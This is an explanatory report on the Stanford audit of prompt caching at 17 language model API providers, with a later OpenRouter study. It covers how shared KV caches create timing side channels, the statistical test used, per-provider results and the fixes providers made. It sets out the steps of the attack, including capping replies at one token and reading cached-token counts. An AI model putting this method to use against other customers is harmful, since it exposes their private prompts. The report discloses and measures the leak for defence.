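# The Stanford audit of prompt caching in commercial language model APIs

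## How prompt caching can reveal another customer's prompt

In September and October 2024, five researchers at Stanford University timed replies from the language models of 17 companies. They detected that eight of the companies were reusing work from earlier prompts to answer later ones faster. At seven of the eight, one customer's prompt could speed up another customer's request, so a customer who got a fast reply could infer that someone else had recently sent the same text.

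The audit began as a senior project by Chenchen Gu, then an undergraduate at Stanford. Gu, Li and colleagues wrote it up as *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* for the course CS 191W, which requires a conference-style paper on the course's website. A revised version, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), went up on the preprint server arXiv on 11 February 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it for its meeting that July. It argues that providers should be open about how they cache, because caching can leak what customers write. Percy Liang, one of the five authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the 17 companies in the audit. The paper discloses this and states that the team audited Together by the same procedure as the other companies and shared nothing with it before publication.

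### Why a matching beginning saves work

An API provider is a company that lets customers send prompts to a language model over the internet and returns the responses. The customer's software connects through an application programming interface (API) instead of a chat window. Before the model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, neural networks that process each token using information from other tokens, which is called "attending to" them. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how strongly other tokens draw on this one, and the value is the information they receive. The model stores these keys and values in a KV cache while it generates a response, because each new token draws on all the tokens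 before it. Prompt caching means keeping the KV cache after the response has ended and reusing it for a later prompt that begins the same way.

Prompt caching works because each token in a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind virtually all chat models, attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A token's key and value therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts have the same first thousand tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both, however the prompts end. The provider can load them from storage and compute only the rest, without changing the model's behavior.

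The unbroken run of tokens at the start of a prompt is its prefix, and a match has to begin at the very first token. Suppose a stored prompt reads "The quick brown fox jumps". A later prompt, "The quick brown fox runs", can reuse the work on the first four words. "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse none of it, although four of its five words are the same and in the same places, because the first word differs and every later key and value depends on it. (Real services may ignore prompts this short. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) set a minimum of 1,024 tokens, with the cached prefix growing from there in steps of 128.)

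Some Transformers use an encoder, in which every token attends to the whole prompt, including later tokens. Changing the last word alters the keys and values of the first, so prefix caching is impossible. Detecting a prefix cache therefore also shows that the model does not use this kind of encoder.

Providers cache prompts because customers often send prompts that begin with the same text. A chat application typically resends the whole conversation with each new message, and a coding assistant may put the same instructions and files before every question. Without a cache, the provider's processors have to process the repeated text each time. Providers pass some of the saving on to customers. OpenAI currently charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for tokens read from the cache on most of its recent models, and a twentieth on GPT-6.2. It charged half when it introduced the feature in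 October 2024. Writing a prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary price, so at the one-tenth rate, using the same prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, instead of ten times.

### Measuring the time to first token

Customers also get their answers sooner, and this speedup is what can reveal information about another customer's prompt. A model has to process the entire prompt before it can start responding. The time to first token (TTFT), measured from when a customer sends a prompt to when the first token of the response arrives, includes that processing. A request that finds a stored matching prefix, called a cache hit, skips much of the work and so has a shorter TTFT than a request that finds none, called a cache miss.

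Caching speeds up long prompts enough to notice without statistics. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which announced the feature in 2024, lists a TTFT of 2.4 seconds for a cached prompt of 100,000 tokens, compared with 11.5 seconds without caching. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, caching reduced the TTFT only from 1.6 seconds to 1.1.

Total response time is a poor measure of time to first token (TTFT), because responses vary in length and generating a few hundred tokens can take far longer than the time a cache hit saves. But most providers, if not all, let customers cap the length of a response. Gu and colleagues set the maximum to one token, so the model processed the prompt, produced a single token and stopped, and the total response time was the TTFT. They mention that where a provider streams the response in pieces as the model generates them, a customer can instead time the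 arrival of the first piece.

A customer can time a request in two ways. Client-side timing uses the customer's own clock to measure the time between sending the request and receiving the reply, including network travel in both directions. Server-side timing uses the provider's record of how long it took to handle the request, which excludes network travel. Some providers send that record with every reply. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a response header (a line of technical information sent with the reply) named "openai-processing-ms", which gives the processing time in milliseconds. Gu and colleagues could obtain server-side times from more than half of the services they tested, often from headers that the providers had not documented.

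The choice of clock matters because the difference between a cache hit and a miss can be tiny. For a small Llama model at Fireworks AI, the server-side times that Gu and colleagues plotted, hits and misses together, range from roughly 0.03 to 0.10 seconds. Client-side times for the same model range from about 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, because they include network delays that vary between requests and can hide a gap of less than a tenth of a second. A single fast reply on the customer's clock is therefore weak evidence of a cache hit, and the audit needed to time hundreds of replies.

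Some providers report how many tokens came from the cache, which makes timing unnecessary. OpenAI's replies have included this count, "cached_tokens", since it launched prompt caching in 2024. However, response times can reveal a cache that a provider has never mentioned.

### From a fast reply to somebody else's prompt

A timing side channel is a leak through how long a system takes, as opposed to what it returns. Prompt caching creates one when two customers use the same cache. Call the account whose prompt may be in the cache the victim, and the account that tries to detect it the attacker. (In the audit the researchers controlled both, so they never probed for a real customer's text.)

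The leak takes three steps:

1. The victim sends a prompt, and the provider stores its KV cache.
2. The attacker, from an ordinary account, sends a guess at how that prompt began. The guess can end in any way at all, since only the prefix has to match.
3. The attacker times the reply. If it comes back unusually fast, somebody has probably sent a prompt with that prefix a short while ago.

An attacker can detect another customer's prompt only while the provider keeps it in the cache. In October 2024, OpenAI typically cleared a cache after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use, so an attacker who guessed the prompt correctly the next morning would not have detected it.

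A slow reply is much weaker evidence against a guess than a fast reply is for it. The victim may never have sent the text, but the cache entry may also have expired, or the guess may have gone to the wrong machine. According to OpenAI, cached work is stored on individual machines, and a request can reuse it only if it reaches a machine that holds a match. Even a fast reply doesn't identify the sender. The attacker learns only that the text they supplied had already passed through the service.

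The attacker does not need to read the cache, because the speed of the reply is evidence that the provider found something in it. The attack therefore still works when the provider stores keys and values instead of the words themselves, or encrypts them, as OpenAI's documentation describes. Fireworks AI also notes in its documentation that, although caching does not change a model's outputs, an adversary could learn from the response time that a particular prompt is in the cache.

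Cache timing attacks have a long history in computer security. Researchers have timed processor caches to recover encryption keys and web caches to uncover users' private information. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks also used cache timing to read data from other programs on the same machine.

### Who shares the cache

The three steps work only if the attacker's request can reach the victim's cache entry. Providers can share caches at several levels, and the audit distinguishes three.

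With per-user caching, each cache serves one person with one login, so users can detect only their own prompts. They might still find out that the provider caches prompts, which the provider may have preferred to keep private.

Per-organization caching shares one cache among all the users in a customer organization, typically a company or research group whose members share a bill and a set of usage limits. Colleagues can therefore probe each other's prompts. For example, a software engineer could test whether someone in the legal department had submitted a particular document, if the engineer could reproduce how the prompt began. Outsiders learn nothing as long as the organization is a single group of people who trust each other. But some businesses send the prompts of many customers through one account, and those customers could probe each other. OpenAI now warns such businesses about "cache-hit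 probing" between their users, and lets them assign each user a separate key to prevent it. Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompt caching*, describes a finer division on its own API, where each workspace within an organization has its own cache.

With global caching, one cache serves all of a provider's customers, so anyone who can open an account can test guesses about any other customer's prompts. The audit detected global caching at seven providers in the autumn of 2024. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), a later study of the same leak, reports that most providers have since moved to per-account or per-organization caches.

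At the time, customers often could not tell which arrangement applied to them. Prompt caching was a new commercial feature. Anthropic announced its version in August 2024 and OpenAI in October, and Gu and colleagues name DeepSeek and Fireworks AI as other providers with recent releases. Others might have been caching prompts without announcing it. Even a provider that announced caching could advertise the speed and the discount without saying who shared the cache. Anthropic left that information out of its launch post but included it in its technical documentation.

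OpenAI was more explicit, stating in its announcement of 1 October 2024 that "Prompt caches are not shared between organizations". It listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1-mini and fine-tuned versions of them as the models that used caching. The list did not include embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The audit detected a cache shared across organizations in one of OpenAI's embedding models.

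## The statistical test for caching

Gu and colleagues collected two large sets of response times that should follow the same pattern unless the service caches prompts. They then calculated how likely chance alone was to produce the difference between the two sets.

### The hypothesis of no caching

The audit begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test is meant to refute. The hypothesis is that nothing the service stores about the victim's prompt affects the TTFT of the attacker's later request. It would be false if the service reused the victim's KV cache and so answered the attacker faster, or if it stored whole replies and returned them to anyone who repeated a prompt. Keeping prompts only for billing wouldn't violate it, because billing records don't change how fast the service answers.

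The attacker sends some requests that begin with text the victim has just sent, and others that are entirely new. If the null hypothesis is true, the service processes both kinds from scratch, so their response times come from the same distribution. The researchers can then calculate how often chance would produce a difference of a given size between the two sets of times, without knowing the shape of that distribution or anything about the provider's hardware, queues or software. This lets them control the false positive rate, which is the probability of reporting caching at a service that has none.

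This reasoning holds only if the two kinds of request are otherwise treated the same. The paper is inconsistent about who sends the entirely new prompts. In its outline of the method the attacker sends them, but in its detailed procedure the victim does. If the victim and attacker use different accounts, the detailed procedure compares times across accounts, and a provider that served one account faster could create a difference without any cache. Having the attacker send both kinds of request avoids this problem.

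### Producing hits and misses

Every prompt in the main audit consisted of 5,000 random uppercase and lowercase letters separated by spaces, as in "m x N j R". Common tokenizers split text at spaces, so each letter becomes one token and the researchers know the prompt's length without access to the provider's tokenizer. Many services add a few tokens of formatting or default instructions, but the number is the same for every prompt.

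Ordinary English would be risky, because another customer might recently have sent the same opening. With 52 possible letters at each position, two random prompts share their first 15 tokens with a probability of 1/52^15, which is below 10^-25. Even if a cache held a billion such prompts, the chance that a new one matched any of them that far would be less than 10^-16. (A match of 15 tokens out of 5,000 would save almost no time anyway.)

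To produce a cache miss, the researchers sent a fresh random prompt and timed the reply. An attempt at a cache hit took three steps:

1. The victim sent a fresh random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times in a row.
2. The researchers replaced the last 250 letters with new random ones and kept the first 4,750, or 95%. They made sure that the first new letter differed from the one it replaced, so that the shared prefix was exactly 4,750 tokens long.
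3. The attacker sent the altered prompt, and the researchers timed the reply.

Because the attacker's request may still reach the wrong machine, the 250 "hit" times in a test can include many misses.

Each test used 250 hit attempts and 250 misses, in random order. If the researchers had collected all the misses in the morning and all the hit attempts in the evening, a change in traffic could have looked like caching. Fahey, who reused the method in late 2025, alternated between hit attempts and misses for the same reason.

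### The largest gap between two curves

Gu and colleagues compared the two sets of times with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test uses a curve for each set, rising from zero to 100%, that shows what share of the replies had arrived by each moment. If cache hits are faster, the curve for the hit attempts rises earlier and lies above the curve for the misses. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. For example, if 60% of the hit attempts but only 30% of the misses had come back within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that point would be 30 percentage points.

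The test uses only the order of the response times. A reply that gets stuck for ten seconds counts no more than one that is slightly slower than all the rest, which is useful when network delays are erratic. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no caching. Hodges, in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, which the audit cites for the method, explains that this probability is the same whatever continuous distribution the two samples share. This generality makes the test less sensitive. Hodges calls it "not very powerful" against a simple shift, in which every time in one group moves by the same amount, so a test designed for shifts might have detected smaller effects.

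The audit used the one-sided version of the test, which counts a gap only where the hit attempts are faster. This makes sense if caching saves time, but it may not always do so. In one of Fahey's tests of the provider Groq, hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses took 0.46, even though Groq's own token counts showed that the cache was working.

The test sorts all 500 times from fastest to slowest and keeps a running count that goes up by one for each hit attempt and down by one for each miss. There are 250 of each, so the count starts and ends at zero, and when it reaches k, the gap between the curves is k/250. Without caching, the labels "hit attempt" and "miss" have nothing to do with speed, so every order of the labels is equally likely. The p-value is the share of those orders in which the count peaks at least as high as it did in the observed order.

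Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, give a short proof of the formula for this share, which goes back to Gnedenko and Korolyuk. Take any walk that reaches height k, and reverse every step after it first gets there. The original walk went down by k from that point to finish at zero, so the reversed one goes up by k and finishes at 2k. Conversely, every walk that finishes at 2k must pass through k, and reversing its later steps gives back one of the original walks. The two groups are therefore equally large, and the second is easy to count. With n times of each kind, a walk finishes at 2k if it has n + k steps up and n − k steps down. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the result is

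p = C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n)

With three response times of each kind, there are C(6, 3) = 20 possible orders, and only one puts all three hit attempts first, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 1/20. With 250 of each, the p-value is 8.6 × 10^-150 for a perfect separation, 1.4 × 10^-9 for a gap of 71/250, and 7.6 × 10^-9 for a gap of 68/250. These last three p-values all appear in the audit's results.

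The formula assumes that no two times are equal, but times that a provider rounds to the millisecond can tie. Ties make the test slightly more cautious, because breaking them at random could only widen the largest gap or leave it the same. The researchers did the counting with *ks_2samp*, a function from SciPy, a free library of scientific software. According to its documentation, the function attempts an exact calculation by default when both samples have fewer than 10,000 values.

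### A threshold of one in a hundred million

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the p-value fell below 10^-8. Researchers in many fields accept a threshold of 0.05, which would require a gap of only 28/250 with 250 measured times per group. The audit's threshold requires a gap of 68/250, almost two and a half times as large. If a hundred such tests were run at this threshold on services without caching, the chance of one or more false positives would be at most one in a million.

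Running several tests on the same question gives chance several opportunities to produce a small p-value. The researchers tried up to three numbers of victim requests, and where a service offered both client-side and server-side times, they tested both. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests: by three for the numbers of victim requests, by two for the two sources of times, and by six where both applied. The formula above shows how little this costs:

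| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Smallest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 68/250 (27.2%) |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^-9 | 69/250 (27.6%) |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^-9 | 70/250 (28.0%) |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^-9 | 71/250 (28.4%) |

The corrections made one result non-significant. A client-side test with a gap of 68/250 had a p-value of 7.6 × 10^-9, which is below 10^-8 but above the halved threshold that applied to it. A gap of 69/250 would have been significant. Gu and colleagues write that every available source of times gave significant results wherever they detected caching, but this test is the one exception.

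### Four levels of sharing

The audit first tested whether a service cached anything, and then how widely it shared the cache. It tested a service at the next level only if it had detected caching at the previous one.

| Level | Victim and attacker | Attacker's prompt | Victim requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | Same user | Identical | 25 |
| Per user | Same user | Same first 95%, new ending | 1, 5, 25 |
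| Per organization | Different users, same organization | Same first 95%, new ending | 1, 5, 25 |
| Global | Different organizations | Same first 95%, new ending | 1, 5, 25 |

The same-prompt test was an inexpensive way to narrow the list of services. Caching is easiest to detect in this test because the whole prompt matches and the victim sends it 25 times, but the test would also detect a service that only stores finished replies. Changing the prompt's ending rules that out, because a stored reply can't be used for a different prompt. A speedup then means that the service has reused work on the part the two prompts share.

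For the other three levels, the researchers started with one victim request and moved to 5 and then 25 only if they had found nothing significant. They skipped the per-organization test if a service had no organizations or they lacked access to that feature. For services without organizations, the global test used two separate users.

### Why the victim sends the prompt more than once

Sending the prompt repeatedly can cache its prefix on more machines, so the attacker's request is more likely to reach one of them.

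A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a service has s servers with separate caches and sends each request to one of them at random. The chance that a particular victim request went to a different server from the attacker's is 1 − 1/s. After V victim requests, the chance that at least one went to the same server, giving the attacker a hit, is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^V

With 40 servers, this is 2.5% after one victim request, 12% after five and 47% after 25. (The number 40 is only an illustration. Gu and colleagues did not know how many servers any provider used, and real services may route requests in less random ways.)

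Suppose also that every real hit is faster than every miss. The failed attempts behave like ordinary misses, so the gap between the curves will be roughly the share of attempts that succeed. A gap of 2.5% or 12% would fall far short of the roughly 28% that the test requires, and random variation would almost never make up the difference. A gap of 47% would pass easily. The test could therefore fail to detect a globally shared cache after five victim requests but easily detect the same cache after 25.

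Where the audit needed the victim to send a prompt 25 times, it showed that the cache was shared. But an attacker can't make a real victim send a prompt 25 times, and a prompt sent only once would have been harder to detect.

The repeated victim requests also account for most of the test's cost. With 25 victim requests, each hit attempt uses 26 prompts of 5,000 tokens, so the 250 attempts use 32.5 million tokens. The 250 misses add 1.25 million, for a total of about 34 million. The chat models in the audit cost between $0.05 and $0.25 per million prompt tokens, so a test cost between $1.69 and $8.44. For GPT-4o mini, a test cost about $5 at OpenAI's price of $0.15 per million uncached input tokens. A test with a single victim request needed only 3.75 million tokens and cost less than a dollar at any of these prices. The replies added little to the cost because the researchers capped their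 length.

### What the test cannot show

A p-value above the threshold does not prove that a service has no cache. Entries can expire, requests can reach the wrong machine, and the time saved may be too small to stand out from other delays. The strict threshold makes missed detections more likely. A p-value of 10^-6, which would be strong evidence in most research, counts as no detection here. Each level of testing depended on the one before, so a service whose caching went undetected in the same-prompt test was not tested for sharing.

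When a provider reports cached tokens, those reports can reveal caching that the timing test missed. DeepSeek's replies confirmed cache hits in the audit, yet the response times showed no significant difference. Fahey had a similar result with GPT-4o mini. When the same account sent both prompts directly to OpenAI, the p-value was 0.13, although OpenAI's token counts showed that the cache was in use. Fahey therefore counted caching as detected if either the times or the token counts showed it.

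A significant result is evidence that the earlier prompt sped up the response to the later one, but response times cannot show what the service stored. When prompts share a beginning but have different endings, the natural explanation is reuse of the KV cache, though another mechanism that saves work on shared prefixes would produce the same pattern.

Hit attempts could also be faster without caching, because each comes right after one or more requests from the victim, while miss attempts have no such requests before them. Those requests might wake an idle machine, which could speed up the next reply whatever the prompt says. The audit's results make this unlikely for at least two services. Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic and GPT-4o mini at OpenAI showed no significant speedup when the victim and attacker belonged to different organizations, even though the victim's requests still came first.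 Having the victim send an unrelated prompt before every miss would test for this effect at any service.

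## Results at 17 providers, their responses and a later test

Gu and colleagues tested one chat model from each of the 17 providers and one embedding model from each of the five that offered a proprietary one. They detected caching in nine of these 22 models. Seven had a global cache, and two had a per-organization cache.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Timing available | p-value below |
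|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | Client | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Global | 5 | Client | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Global | 1 | Both | 1.7 × 10^-9 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Global | 5 | Both | 1.7 × 10^-9 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | Both | 1.7 × 10^-9 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Global | 1 | Client | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
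| Replicate | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Global | 1 | Server | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Per organization | 1 | Client | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | Per organization | 1 | Both | 1.7 × 10^-9 |

The last column gives the corrected threshold that each p-value had to fall below, which is stricter where the researchers had both client-side and server-side times. Many of the p-values were below the threshold by many orders of magnitude. In at least one test, all 250 hit attempts were faster than every miss.

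Among the global caches, those at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate were the easiest to detect, because the victim had to send each prompt only once. The victim had to send each prompt five times at Deep Infra and Lepton, and 25 times for the embedding model at both Azure and OpenAI.

Calling a cache "global" is partly an inference, because the researchers used their own accounts and sent all their requests from California. If a prompt from one account speeds up a request from an account in a different organization, presumably any two customers could affect each other this way. But the audit did not test whether customers in Europe and California shared a cache.

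### The same model at different companies

Whether the researchers detected a cache depended heavily on which company ran the model. GPT-4o mini had a per-organization cache at OpenAI, but they detected none for the same model at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Claude 3 Haiku had a cache at Anthropic and no detectable one at Amazon. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, so any company can run it. It had a global cache at four companies and no detectable cache at three others (Hyperbolic, OctoAI and Together AI). The exception was text-embedding-3-small, which gave the same result at Azure and OpenAI, including the same number of victim requests. Perhaps the two companies ran it on similar software.

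Caching could also differ between one company's models. OpenAI and Azure both had a global cache for their embedding models, but OpenAI's chat model had no global cache and Azure's had no detectable cache. The audit's findings for one model therefore may not apply to a provider's other models. At companies with proprietary models, the researchers tested only the cheapest chat model in the newest family. At companies that mainly host open-weight models, they tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama. At Fireworks, they also tested other sizes of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and detected caching in every size they tried, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

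The audit detected no caching at nine providers: Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together AI. It tested their models only at the first stage, in which the same user repeatedly sent an identical prompt. These included embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral.

Together AI is the company that Liang co-founded. The result is convenient for Together, but eight other companies got the same result from the same procedure. Gu and colleagues also state that Together had no influence on the methods, the choice of providers or the results, and that the other four authors had no conflicts of interest. (Hashimoto's acknowledged funding included gifts from Amazon and Google, which the audit also covered.)

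### Checking the test against known caches

The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are a useful check on the method because Anthropic and OpenAI had already documented that users in the same organization shared a cache and that separate organizations did not. For both companies, the test detected sharing within an organization but not between organizations. Gu and colleagues did not count this documented sharing as a vulnerability.

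OpenAI's embedding model was not among the models listed in the company's announcement, so its global cache did not strictly contradict the promise that organizations would not share caches. But a customer who had read that promise would have had little reason to expect a global cache.

The client-side p-value of 7.6 × 10^-9 that narrowly missed its corrected threshold came from this embedding model's test with identical prompts. The server-side times did pass, so the model still qualified for the later stages. The miss hardly weakens the finding, since the later test between organizations gave significant results for both client-side and server-side times.

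The timing test missed DeepSeek's cache, although the company's token counts confirmed that it was working. Two-sided tests, which would also have detected cache hits that were slower than misses, showed no significant difference either. The researchers do not explain why. DeepSeek said that different users did not share a cache, and the researchers' tests supported this.

The total of eight providers therefore includes only those whose caching the researchers could detect by timing. Counting DeepSeek, at least nine of the 17 were caching prompts, and the other eight may have been too.

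### What the providers changed

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes to reduce the leak, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. OpenAI had patched its embedding API before the paper came out.

The paper does not name the five. Even if all five were among the seven providers with global caches, as many as two of the seven may have left theirs unchanged. Fireworks, Deep Infra, Microsoft, Perplexity and Replicate do not appear to have commented publicly on the audit, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which providers fixed what, or when.

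Several of these companies now say in their documentation who shares a cache. None of the pages described below mentions the audit, and a provider could have had other reasons to separate its customers' caches.

Fireworks AI gives each account a separate cache on its serverless service, where customers share machines, "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". A dedicated deployment, which runs a model for one customer, uses a single cache for all requests by default. If that customer runs an application for many people, those people could probe each other's prompts. The customer can prevent this by attaching an isolation key to each request, since requests with different keys never share cached work.

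According to Deep Infra's *Prompt Caching*, every account has its own cache for each model. If the company follows this rule, the cache sharing that the audit detected there is no longer possible.

Microsoft's position on the embedding model is less clear. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that Azure subscriptions do not share caches, but it also describes the feature as unavailable for models without chat-type operations, which would include embedding models. Yet the audit detected a global cache for an embedding model on Azure in 2024. Microsoft may have removed that cache since, or the page may describe only the caching that Microsoft offers as a product. Customers cannot turn caching off for the models that support it, which now include every Azure OpenAI model from GPT-4o onward.

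For Perplexity, Replicate and Lepton, it remains unclear whether customers still share a cache.

OpenAI still says that organizations do not share caches and that a cache in one processing region cannot serve requests in another. The remaining exposure is within an organization. A business can give each of its customers a separate key, which OpenAI recommends using on all of that customer's requests. OpenAI says this "helps prevent" cache-hit probing but does not guarantee that it will.

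The protection these keys give depends on what they separate. OpenAI's documentation says in one place that a key separates cache reuse between groups of requests, but elsewhere it refers to separate "cache accounting" (the token counts and charges). If a key separated only the accounting, one customer's prompt could still speed up another's request, and a timing attack might still work. For models before GPT-5.6, the documentation says that keys influence which machine receives a request but do not guarantee a particular one.

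OpenAI can also keep prompts in its cache for longer than the five to ten minutes usual during the audit. For GPT-5.6 and later, the minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, and customers can pay for 12 hours. Anyone who shares a cache with the victim therefore has more time to test guesses.

Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own API, on its Claude Platform on Amazon Web Services and on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, it separates them only by organization. Two departments in a company, each with its own workspace, would therefore have separate caches on Anthropic's API but could share one if the company used Claude through Bedrock.

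### A shared account behind a gateway

All of these policies depend on an account or organization belonging to people who can safely share a cache. This condition does not hold for an API gateway such as OpenRouter, which lets its customers reach many model providers through one interface. By default, OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats OpenRouter's many unrelated customers as one organization. One customer can therefore detect another's prompts even if the provider never shares caches between organizations.

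Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested whether this happens in practice. The study, presented at a workshop in May 2026, covered one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey adapted the Stanford procedure, using random prompts of 4,096 tokens and keeping the first 95% the same for each attempt to produce a cache hit. Fahey tested each provider directly, through OpenRouter with its default credentials, and through OpenRouter with the customers' own provider keys. Each of these three tests was run once with a single account and once with separate accounts for victim and attacker, with 250 pairs of timings collected in each run.

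The results with separate accounts were:

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4.1 × 10^-15 | p = 0.61 |
| Groq | p = 0.0083, no reported hits | p = 0.0017, 100% reported hits | p = 0.69, no reported hits |
| OpenAI | p = 0.69, no reported hits | p = 0.61, 4.8% reported hits | p = 0.16, no reported hits |

"Reported hits" are replies in which the provider stated that more than 90% of the shared prefix came from the cache. The 100% for Groq refers to replies that included a token count.

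Timing tests between OpenRouter customers gave a significant result only for Fireworks. For OpenAI and Groq, the evidence for sharing comes entirely from the token counts. Timing was unlikely to reveal sharing at OpenAI, because it failed to detect the company's cache even when the same account sent both prompts. It also failed to detect Groq's cache when one account sent both prompts through OpenRouter, although the token counts showed that the cache was working.

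This is a weakness of the timing test, but it gives no reason to doubt the sharing. The prompts were long strings of random letters, so a reported hit on thousands of matching tokens cannot be a coincidence. The counts also make an attack easier, because an OpenRouter customer probing Groq's cache could see from the reply whether a guess had matched, without timing anything.

The OpenAI result is the weakest of the three. Only 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) were hits, far below the 50% that Fahey's own rule requires before the token counts qualify as a detection. Fahey still reports it as sharing, which seems logically right because even one such hit between accounts means that the separation had failed. The practical threat is much smaller than at Groq. Requests landing on the wrong machine don't fully explain the low rate, because a single OpenRouter account got hits on more than half of its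 attempts. Something may have been keeping most OpenRouter customers apart at OpenAI, but Fahey does not identify it.

The evidence that direct access was safe is stronger than the high p-values alone. For each provider, at least one signal worked when victim and attacker used the same account (response times for Fireworks, token counts for Groq and OpenAI) but disappeared when they used different accounts. The same happened with the customers' own keys, which suggests that OpenRouter's shared credentials were the cause.

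When Groq was accessed directly with separate accounts, hit attempts took 0.29 seconds on average and misses took 0.43 (p = 0.0083). Fahey omits this p-value when giving the range for direct access as 0.13 to 0.69. The timing difference is weak evidence of cache sharing, because one or two values this low across 18 comparisons could easily be chance and Groq reported no cached tokens in that test.

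The audit's results can also go out of date quickly. Gu and colleagues detected no caching at Groq in autumn 2024, but a year later Groq's own token counts showed that it was caching prompts for a different model.

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was then private. Fahey sent an invitation but got no response. There has been no public sign of a fix since then, though OpenRouter could have made one without announcing it. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* describes "provider sticky routing", which sends a customer's later requests to the same provider endpoint to increase cache hits. This does not by itself stop two customers from sharing a cache.

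## What a cache hit can reveal, and how to prevent it

An attacker can use a cache hit to learn that another customer has sent a particular text. Cache hits can also reveal how a model is built, and they might help an attacker recover an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues could detect known text across accounts at seven providers and learned something about how one OpenAI model is built, but their attempts to recover unknown prompts failed.

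### Confirming a guess

The researchers used average precision to measure how accurately an attacker could judge whether a single reply was a cache hit. The audit's p-values are evidence that caching existed, but they don't measure this accuracy. Suppose an attacker treats every reply faster than some cutoff as a hit. Precision is the share of those replies that came from hit attempts, and recall is the share of all hit attempts that the cutoff catches. Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5 here because the audit had equal numbers of hit attempts and misses.

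| Provider | Client-side times | Server-side times |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | – | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.90 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.84 | – |
| Deep Infra | 0.84 | – |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Azure (embedding model) | 0.80 | – |
| OpenAI (embedding model) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Fireworks | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.8 does not mean that an attacker would be right 80% of the time. The fastest replies were almost all hits, but many hit attempts took about as long as ordinary misses. One very fast reply was therefore good evidence that a guess was right, while an ordinary reply said little either way. (Some of the slow hit attempts had probably reached a machine without the stored prompt, so no timing method could have caught them.)

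A real attacker would face worse odds, because most guesses would be wrong. Suppose a time cutoff catches half of all hits and wrongly flags 1% of misses. If hits and misses are equally common, 98% of the flagged replies are hits, but if only one guess in 1,000 is right, fewer than 5% are. The audit was too small to rule out a 1% error rate, because even if a test flagged none of its 250 misses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. A fast reply is therefore convincing if the attacker already had good reason to suspect a particular text, but much less so if the attacker was trying a long list of guesses.

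Gu and colleagues also varied one factor at a time at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, where a single victim request had been enough to detect a global cache. They first varied prompt length from 5 to 5,000 tokens. Average precision was high and stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. They then kept the prompt at 1,000 tokens and reduced the matching part from the whole prompt to 25 tokens. Average precision again fell to chance.

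Model size had no clear effect on the score across the Llama models at Fireworks, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. This is a little surprising, because a larger model does more computation per token, so a cache hit should save more time. Perhaps Fireworks ran its larger models on more processors.

Short questions were therefore hard to detect, even when all users shared a cache. The prompts at risk were long ones that an attacker could reproduce from the first token, such as one that opens with a published contract. If an application puts its own instructions before the user's text, the attacker needs to know those too.

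### Recovering an unknown prompt

To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker would have to guess it piece by piece, keeping each continuation that produced a hit. Gu and colleagues could not make this work. There can be thousands of possible next tokens, and they could not reliably detect one extra token in the cache. A single wrong choice ends the search, because nothing added after it can match. Guessing several tokens at once would make a correct guess easier to detect, but the number of combinations grows exponentially.

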